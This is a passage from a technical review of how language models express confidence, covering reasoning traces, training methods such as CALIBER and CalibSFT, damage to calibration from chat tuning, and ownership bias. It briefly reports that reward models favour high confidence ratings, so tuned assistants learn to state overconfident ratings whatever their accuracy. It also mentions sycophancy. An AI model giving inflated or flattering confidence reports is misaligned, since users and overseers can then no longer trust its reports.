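When the models state their confidence as a bare number, the reasoning model loses most of its ECE advantage, but its ranking advantage grows. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a worse ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217) but a better AUROC (0.784 against 0.702). Long reasoning seems to give the model better information about which answers are doubtful, but whether its ratings are well calibrated depends largely on the prompt.

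Yoon and colleagues then tested where the improvement comes from. They cut each trace off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model immediately answer and rate its confidence. On the factual questions, the reasoning models' ratings improved steadily as they saw more of the trace, while the other models showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen named Cleisthenes as the founder of Athens's council of 500 at every cut-off point. Its confidence fell when Pericles came up in the trace and rose again when the model ruled him out.

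In a second test, GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, and the model rated its answers after reading the edited versions. These are the TriviaQA results:

| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
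| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence added little. (For that row, the researchers dropped the end of the trace without using GPT-4.1.) Deleting the hedging phrases pushed the ratings too high but improved the ranking, so the hedges mainly affected how high the ratings were. Removing the alternatives and second thoughts hurt calibration the most, leaving ECE slightly worse than with no trace. The rating therefore depends heavily on what the trace says, but because this last edit also leaves a one-sided argument for the answer, it can't show whether exploring matters or just the presence of counterevidence in the text.

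Ordinary chat models can benefit too. GLM-4's TriviaQA ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 when it was given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. Lengthening a finished trace by adding "Wait," to the end and letting the model continue did not consistently improve calibration.

### Whether more reasoning causes overconfidence

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident. On their account, a model commits to an answer in its first few tokens and the rest of its reasoning tends to support that answer, so its confidence grows as the reasoning gets longer, even if the answer is wrong.

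Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. They used four prompts to vary the amount of reasoning: none, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checks. In a follow-up message, they asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1. Each average rating below is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

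| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average rating | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy was largest with no reasoning and smallest with the most, so these figures do not show overconfidence growing with the amount of reasoning. The ratings hardly moved, so the changes in the gap came mostly from accuracy. The reported ECEs can't be right if they describe the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than this gap. With no reasoning, it would have to be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value.

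The sample is also small and possibly skewed. Only 574 of 1,368 replies contained a usable answer and rating. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the unusable replies may be the hesitant ones, which would make the remaining ratings look too confident. The replies also include some from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested only without reasoning.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model that wrote longer solutions on request, and Yoon and colleagues also found no steady improvement when ordinary chat models wrote more. Tian and colleagues' null result for one-sentence explanations fits this pattern. Hiremath and Hiremath also asked for a bare number, the format in which even reasoning models lost most of their advantage in ECE. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a small chat model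 will keep giving nearly every answer a confidence above 95%, however much it writes, if it already does so.

There is better evidence that reasoning models judge traces too leniently. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) gave five R1-Distill models questions with reasoning traces and asked whether each trace was helpful. The models were much better at recognizing correct traces as helpful than incorrect ones as unhelpful. A confidence rating based on the same judgement would tend to be too high for wrong answers.

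A separate rating step gives the model another chance to find a mistake. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of whether reasoning models know when they are right, uses a prompt containing a problem and its solution, with instructions to analyse both before giving a confidence score. The model may reason step by step if that helps. This step still depends on the model's ability to recognize a bad argument, so a model that is lenient towards wrong traces could be lenient here too.

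### A rating before reasoning and a rating after it

A model can also rate its chances before it starts reasoning, but that rating answers a different question. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace, $\hat y$ for the answer and $c = 1$ for a correct answer, *CALIBER* defines the two quantities as

$$p_{\text{before}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat y).$$

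The rating before reasoning estimates how often the model solves the question. If the model succeeds in six out of ten attempts, the ideal rating is always 60%. The rating after reasoning estimates whether this answer is right, so it should be high after a sound attempt and low after a failed one. A program could use the earlier rating to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, and the later one to decide whether to accept an answer.

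In one problem from the paper, 196 people are ill with flu after two rounds of infection, and the model must find how many people each carrier infects on average. Before solving it, the model put its chance of being correct at 80%. Its equation gave about 13.5, but the answer had to be a whole number. It answered 14 and put its chance of being correct at 30%, and the answer was marked wrong.

CALIBER trains models to give both ratings in one reply. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 replies to each question. The reward for the first rating is highest when it matches the share of the 32 that are correct. The reward for the second is highest when it matches the correctness of its own reply (1 if correct, 0 if not). The table compares this with training a single rating on the same mathematics data. The scores are for the rating after reasoning wherever there is one. "Shared"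 means the target was the share of correct replies, and "own" means it was the reply's own correctness.

| Rating trained | 7B, ECE | 7B, AUROC | 30B, ECE | 30B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewarded for correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Before reasoning, shared | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After reasoning, shared | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After reasoning, own | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
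| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The 30-billion-parameter model trained to rate only before reasoning had an excellent ECE but an AUROC at chance. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would get by always giving a rating equal to its accuracy. The comparison slightly favors all the trained models, because the researchers used the same math test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

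The CALIBER paper swapped the two targets to test whether the matching matters. On the mathematics questions, the swapped version had slightly lower ECE for the 7B model (0.024 against 0.028) but much higher ECE for the 30B model (0.087 against 0.022). On three other question sets, the matched version had lower ECE at both sizes, such as 0.111 against 0.256 on TriviaQA for the 30B model. The swapped run began with 400 steps of training on one target, while CALIBER's 30B model had only 100 such steps, so the schedule may explain part of that difference.

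CALIBER's average ratings show how much the 30B model learned from its own trace:

| Questions | Answer | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Right | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| Mathematics | Wrong | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA | Right | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong | 0.885 | 0.525 |
| SimpleQA | Right | 0.878 | 0.534 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 0.876 | 0.443 |

Before reasoning, the model was about 88% confident even on SimpleQA, where it got 5% of the answers right. Reasoning lowered its confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, but its ratings on SimpleQA were still far too high. The 7B model's first ratings were more informative, averaging 0.785 on mathematics questions it went on to get right and 0.626 on the others.

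### When the sampled ratings barely vary

Reinforcement learning can only compare ratings that the model writes, which made the first ratings in CALIBER hard to train. All replies to a question share the same target, so if the model gives nearly the same rating each time, the rewards are nearly equal and the model learns little from them. The researchers had to train the first rating alone for a while before adding the other rewards.

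*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* treats this as a general obstacle. Three reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, gave fewer than 5% of their answers a rating below 0.5, even though many were wrong. A common reward is

$$R = y - (\hat p - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat p$ is the stated rating. A wrong answer rated 0.9 earns −0.81, while one rated 0.1 earns −0.01, so the reward favours honest ratings. But the training signal for each possible rating $i$ is

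$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the rating's logit, $\pi_i$ its probability, $u_i$ its expected reward for calibration and $J$ the average of that reward over all ratings. A rating that the model almost never writes gets almost no signal, however good it would be.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model rates its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it writes 95% in 98% of cases, the push away from 95% is about 0.006. If it writes each rating half the time, the push is 0.076, almost thirteen times as strong. In the first case, there is also an 85% chance that none of the eight replies sampled per question in the experiments contains the 40% rating.

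Reinforcement learning lowered ECE for Qwen3-8B, but mainly by shifting the ratings towards the average accuracy. Training with three different reward schemes lowered ECE from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but also lowered AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. A model trained with the reward above was 39 percentage points less accurate on a hard mathematics set than on an easy one, but its average rating was only about 10 points lower.

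The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each mathematics question and gave each reply a target rating, the average of the question's success rate and the reply's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question solved 60% of the time, a right reply gets 0.80 and a wrong one 0.30. This combines the two targets that CALIBER keeps separate. They then replaced the model's ratings with the targets and drew equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61% of the raw targets were 0 or 1. They trained the model on the ratings in all the replies but on the reasoning only in the correct ones.

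On the eight mathematics test sets, adding this stage before reinforcement learning with the same reward cut average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. On eight sets covering trivia, reading comprehension and other reasoning, the three most common values fell from 66% to 10% of all ratings. Accuracy rose by about 2 points in both groups. The added stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. Supervised tuning alone, however, lowered AUROC on the non-mathematical sets from 0.657 to 0.612.

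The researchers also tested a score computed from the token probabilities of the rating, a version of the weighting described earlier. After the model wrote "0.", they read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next and averaged the midpoints of the corresponding intervals:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

The table compares this score with the stated rating and with a third score, the average rating among replies that gave the most common answer. "RL" means reinforcement learning with the reward above.

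| Score | AUROC, mathematics, RL only | AUROC, mathematics, CalibSFT then RL | Brier, other tasks, RL only | Brier, other tasks, CalibSFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| Digit probabilities | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.312 | 0.228 |
| Average rating of agreeing replies | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.306 | 0.228 |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised tuning. Reading the digit probabilities instead of the written rating added just over 0.01 to the AUROC on mathematics, with or without CalibSFT, and made little difference to the Brier score on the other tasks. The third score is not fully comparable because it applies to the most common answer, which was right more often than a single reply.

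Even the improved ratings could be far off outside mathematics. The model trained with CalibSFT and reinforcement learning answered 24% of the factual questions in NQOpen correctly, and its stated ratings had a Brier score of 0.264. Rating every answer at 24% would have given a better score of 0.181.

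## What chat tuning does to each score

Most of the models people use have gone through chat tuning, and researchers noticed early that this training changes a model's probabilities as well as its style. The best-known evidence is a pair of calibration curves in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare GPT-4's probabilities for the option letters with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after tuning. The base model's probabilities were close to its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after tuning. OpenAI published the curves without an ECE, so estimates of how much tuning worsens calibration have to come from later studies of open models.

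A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in an assistant tuned with human feedback. They largely fixed its calibration on three test sets by dividing all its logits by a temperature of 2.5, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 0.4 and rescaling. For example, answer letters with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.65, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. The most likely letter stays the same, but its probability is no longer close to 1.

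One temperature worked on all three sets, so the tuning had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities, much as if it had multiplied the logits by a constant. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that this happens because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. They also warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

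### Why a base model is calibrated at all

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models are calibrated. A base model learns by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Miscalibration makes this penalty larger than it needs to be. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% on its favourite answer and is right 60% of the time. Treating all other answers as one, its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673.

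The researchers generalize this to whole answers grouped by meaning. Let $c$ be the probability that the model's answer $z$ has its most likely meaning. The adjustment in the example has the form

$$\tilde p(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning,} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is any function of $c$ with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. Whether real training gets that far is an assumption, though a mild one: it requires only that training doesn't leave easy improvements unused.

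The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to reach each answer. That should hold for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the model was.

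One study covered more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. It measured confidence with the repeated-sampling form of answer probability, which meant sampling 50 replies to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. The tuned models were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident.

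Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, but it pushed base models in the other direction, toward underconfidence. On school mathematics problems, the most common of a base model's 50 answers was almost always right, although it often made up only a modest share of the 50.

### Where the damage happens

Developers usually tune a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies, with the same cross-entropy penalty as before. Preference training then uses pairs of replies in which one is better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to score replies as people would, then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one without a reward model.

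Nakkiran and colleagues' argument covers only the training stages that use cross-entropy. To test it, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

Supervised fine-tuning probably harms calibration too. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the calibration of option-letter probabilities for successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after a last stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model of the closely related Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 0.095 on the same questions, so DPO appears to have done more damage than supervised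 fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which protects calibration on text like the training data, but example replies to users are a poor match for medical exams.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to "preference collapse". If 70% of raters prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, a model that matched them would divide its probability 70 to 30 between the two. In practice, preference training overshoots:

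$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model's probability, $x$ the prompt and the right-hand side the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The researchers argue that the habit carries over to exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. It is a plausible account, but the experiments mainly test repairs. Nor is the damage the same everywhere. The researchers chose four models that were badly calibrated and left out Meta's own tuned Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent.

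One repair was a single temperature. The other was more fine-tuning, on the correct letters of 3,000 labelled exam questions. These are the ECEs on 2,000 further questions from the same sets:

| Model | Tuned | Tuned, one temperature | Tuned, then fine-tuned on exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
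| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Fine-tuning looks better here, and it raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But when the researchers computed calibration error over all four options instead of only the chosen one, the single temperature had the lower error for all four models. On science questions from a set that neither method had used, each method had the lower ECE for two models. Dividing the logits by a constant, which Kadavath and colleagues tried three years earlier, still corrects a good part of the miscalibration from chat tuning.

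### Reward models that like high ratings

Preference collapse concerns token probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a separate cause of overconfidence that affects stated confidence. They asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings were spread widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterward.

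The researchers suspected the reward models, whose training data seldom include confidence ratings. To test this, they took pairs of replies from a benchmark for reward models and added a random rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same reply had different ratings, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, whether the reply was good or bad. They also chose the worse reply of a pair much more often when it had the high rating and the better reply had the low one. An assistant trained to maximize such a reward model's score would learn to write high numbers, whatever it could infer about its answers.

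One remedy is to retrain the reward model on such copies, so that it prefers the high rating on a good reply and the low rating on a bad one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic. The training program removes the rating from the reply, gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With $s$ for the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant's reward is

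$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 gets a higher reward with a confidence rating of 0.9 (2.8) than with a rating of 0.1 (1.2). A reply that scores 0 gets a lower reward with a rating of 0.9 (−0.8) than with a rating of 0.1 (0.8).

Ordinary preference training generally raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and AUROC. Both remedies gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary training on the two model families tested. With the retrained reward model, Llama-3-8B's ECE on school mathematics fell by 6.4 points and its accuracy rose by 2.7. Neither remedy needs labelled answers, which saves money, but it also means that training fits the ratings to the reward model's scores, so wrong answers that people prefer will get high ratings too.

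### Borrowing the base model's confidence

A user who has no labelled answers and can't retrain anything may still have access to the base model. Luo and colleagues use it as a reference, choosing the temperature that brings the tuned model's letter probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of unlabelled questions.

Fitting the temperature on all questions makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different letters. Suppose the tuned model chooses A, but the base model gives A only 15%. Any lean towards A then moves the tuned model away from the base model, so the best temperature for this question is infinite, which makes all four letters equally likely. Such questions raise the temperature for all the others. In addition, the base model's confidence reflects its own accuracy, which is usually lower than the tuned model's. The solution is to fit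 the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same letter.

The table gives the ECE on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects. The last column uses labelled questions.

| Tuned model | Stated confidence | Letters, raw | Letters, base model as reference | Letters, labelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.255 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
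| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The unlabelled method did about as well as the labelled one, though the labelled one had only a small validation set for each subject. It also worked on P(True), where the ECE for the tuned Qwen2.5-32B on TruthfulQA fell from 0.310 to 0.052.

The reference model can be unrelated to the model being calibrated. For example, calibrating GPT-4o against the base version of Gemma-3-12B cut its ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes another method of this kind that also leaves the tuned model's weights unchanged.

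Luo and colleagues also report that, after the correction, answers above any given confidence threshold are more accurate. This is largely a change of scale, because fewer answers now reach a threshold such as 0.9 and those that do are a more select group.

### Six models, with and without the template

None of these studies separates the effect of the training from that of the chat template, because researchers normally test a tuned model in chat form. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, each in three setups: the base model, the tuned model given the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. The score was the probability of the option letters.

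| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Average** | **0.062** | **0.193** | **0.220** |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the plain and chat prompts, so the template's own effect may be smaller than these figures. Calibration worsened more in the smaller model of each family than in the larger one, and it worsened least in the Llama models.

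The paper describes these figures as covering all four letters, but they are consistent with scoring only the chosen letter. In chat form, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had a Brier score of 0.416, which is about what a probability near 1 on every chosen letter would give. Scoring all four letters, with probabilities that add up to 1, can't produce a Brier score above 0.32 at that accuracy. The figures are valid for comparing the three versions, but they aren't directly comparable with the next test's results, which used all four options.

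One large study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At every size, the tuned models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC for both token probabilities and stated percentages. They also did better on a third score, in which another model judged how much the reply hedged.

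The conflict with the Qwen3 rows above probably comes from differences in measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read one letter after a bare question, a format that suits a base model. Tao and colleagues had each model write short reasoning, an answer and a confidence rating in a fixed format, and their token score was the geometric mean over the whole reply. A base model has not learned to follow such instructions. So tuning can sharpen the probabilities of the answer and also make a model better at producing a usable reply and rating.

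### Rating every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested scores that ask about an answer: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They did not ask the model to choose. They inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked for the confidence in it. These are the average ECEs over the six models:

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
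|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

Chat tuning made all three scores worse, so asking the model for its confidence does not avoid the problem. P(True) had a lower ECE than the stated percentages for every model in every version. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.113 for P(True) and 0.414 for the stated percentages.

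These numbers look bad largely because of the test's design. Three of every four rated answers are wrong, and many are options the model would never have chosen. A model that rated everything at 100% would get an ECE of 0.75, close to the 0.713 for Gemma 3 4B's percentages. A model that rated everything at 25% would get an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an excellent P(True) ECE of 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, so its ratings were no more informative than a constant rating. The tuned models' percentages had an average Brier score of 0.547 in chat form.

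In ordinary use, by contrast, a model rates only the one answer it picked as best. This difference helps explain why Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence offsets some of the damage to token probabilities, while the percentages do so badly in this test.

The percentages can also differ from those the model would have written for a user. For each possible rating, the researchers took the log-probability and subtracted the rating's log-probability in a neutral prompt without the question, then chose the rating with the highest result. This correction removes a bias towards short ratings.

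### Whose answer it is

Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from tokens that a third party supplied. The turn markers in a chat template provide one, but they can be wrong because a researcher can put any answer in either turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether tuned models are biased towards answers that appear to be their own. In one condition, the answer being rated was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the user's next message asked for a confidence rating. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rating was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

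| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| **Average** | **15.8** | **18.1** | **26.8** |

The researchers call this "ownership bias". All eighteen differences are positive and statistically significant, but their size varies widely, and the order of the three scores holds only on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, stated ratings hardly changed but P(True) rose by 11 points.

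The extra confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right. The models rated some wrong answers near zero in the user's turn but as high as 60% in the assistant's turn. Ratings of the four options should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn, depending on the score.

Part of the effect may come from the wording. The confidence question used the phrase "your answer" when it was about the assistant's answer and "the answer" in the other version, and the instruction before the question also differed. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the turn and of wording that attributes the answer to the model.

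These models gave an answer less confidence when it appeared in the user's message than when it was presented as their own. Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user, should have the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats its supposed choice as evidence, since it would presumably not have given an answer that it doubted. But the user's message presented the answer neutrally, as on an exam sheet, and the user did not claim to believe it. A user who insists on an answer might still get a sycophantic rating.

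### Presenting the answer as the user's

The bias suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer in a user message when asking for the rating. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The phrases were then better calibrated than the base models' phrases, which had an ECE of 0.340, but P(True) still had twice the base models' ECE.

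Since most of the rated answers were wrong, any change that lowers ratings would have reduced ECE in this test. Brier scores are a stricter check. With the answer in the user's turn, the average Brier score improved from 0.297 to 0.208 for P(True) and from 0.433 to 0.181 for phrases. The constant rating of 25% would have scored 0.1875. The average for phrases is this low because the two Qwen3 models scored about 0.06, while the other four ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

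Tests without answer options are fairer, because the model rates only one answer to each question. The table shows how many points the assistant's turn added to confidence and to ECE, averaged over the same six models.

| Questions | Confidence: P(True) | Confidence: percentage | Confidence: phrase | ECE: P(True) | ECE: percentage | ECE: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
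| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |

The bias persisted but was mostly smaller than on MMLU with options. On the mathematics problems, it nearly vanished for the two larger models that had earlier shown some of the strongest effects. Moving the answer changed the ECE by at most 1.1 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.0 points for Gemma 3 27B.

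GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed the same pattern on MMLU. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, its confidence was 7.6 points higher for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases, and its ECE was 7.7 to 11.3 points higher. The rise in its Brier score was statistically significant only for phrases.

The fix resembles Xiong and colleagues' self-probing prompt and is easy to try, since it needs only one extra call and works with any chat interface. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether moving the answer helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones or mainly lowers its ratings. They also tested only questions with a definite right answer. A user who has labelled answers could compare the fix with recalibration on the same data.

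## What stated confidence is computed from inside the model

Lin and colleagues' work on GPT-3 gave evidence that stated confidence is more than the answer's token probabilities put into words, since the ratings GPT-3 was trained to give did not simply copy its logits. If ratings only restated the probabilities, the two scores would differ only in scale and rounding. Newer studies look for the source of the ratings in the numbers a model computes while it processes the text.

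### When the model forms its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) sets out two hypotheses. On the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by going back over the question and the answer. On the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model estimates its confidence as it completes the answer, stores the estimate and retrieves it when asked.

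The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, on TriviaQA questions. Gemma first answered each question. A second prompt then contained the question, Gemma's answer, and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence phrases. This prompt ended with a colon, and the rating had to come next. Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12.

Gemma passes text through a stack of 62 layers. After each layer, every token position has its own list of numbers, called its activations, and the activations at the last position determine the next token. Attention is the step in which a position takes in information from other positions, but only earlier ones. The activations at the line break right after the answer therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt. If those activations control the rating, Gemma must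 have computed at least part of its estimate before the request.

The researchers first tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one position and layer. To get these numbers, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but only at later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the position just before the answer. The position before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, so steering there should have changed the ratings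 if they merely reported those probabilities.

Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating after researchers have removed the information the rating depends on. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with average values from other questions, and ratings that had been high fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon in the late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as expected, because Gemma generates its rating directly from that position.

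The line break could still have held information about the answer's content that only correlates with confidence. To check, the researchers took a question that Gemma had rated high and replaced its line-break activations with those from a question that Gemma had rated low. The rating fell, although the prompt was unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused some general disruption but no such shift.

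Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed only about 10% of the ratings, the same as blocking its attention to an unimportant token, so Gemma was not computing its confidence from scratch at the colon. They then used a shorter prompt, which asked for one digit from 0 to 9, to trace how the information reached the colon. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. The information thus moves from the answer's tokens to the line break in the middle layers, and from there to the colon several layers later.

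This route accounts for only part of the rating. With the ten-phrase prompt, blocking the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the tokens of the long instructions. Blocking every later position from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

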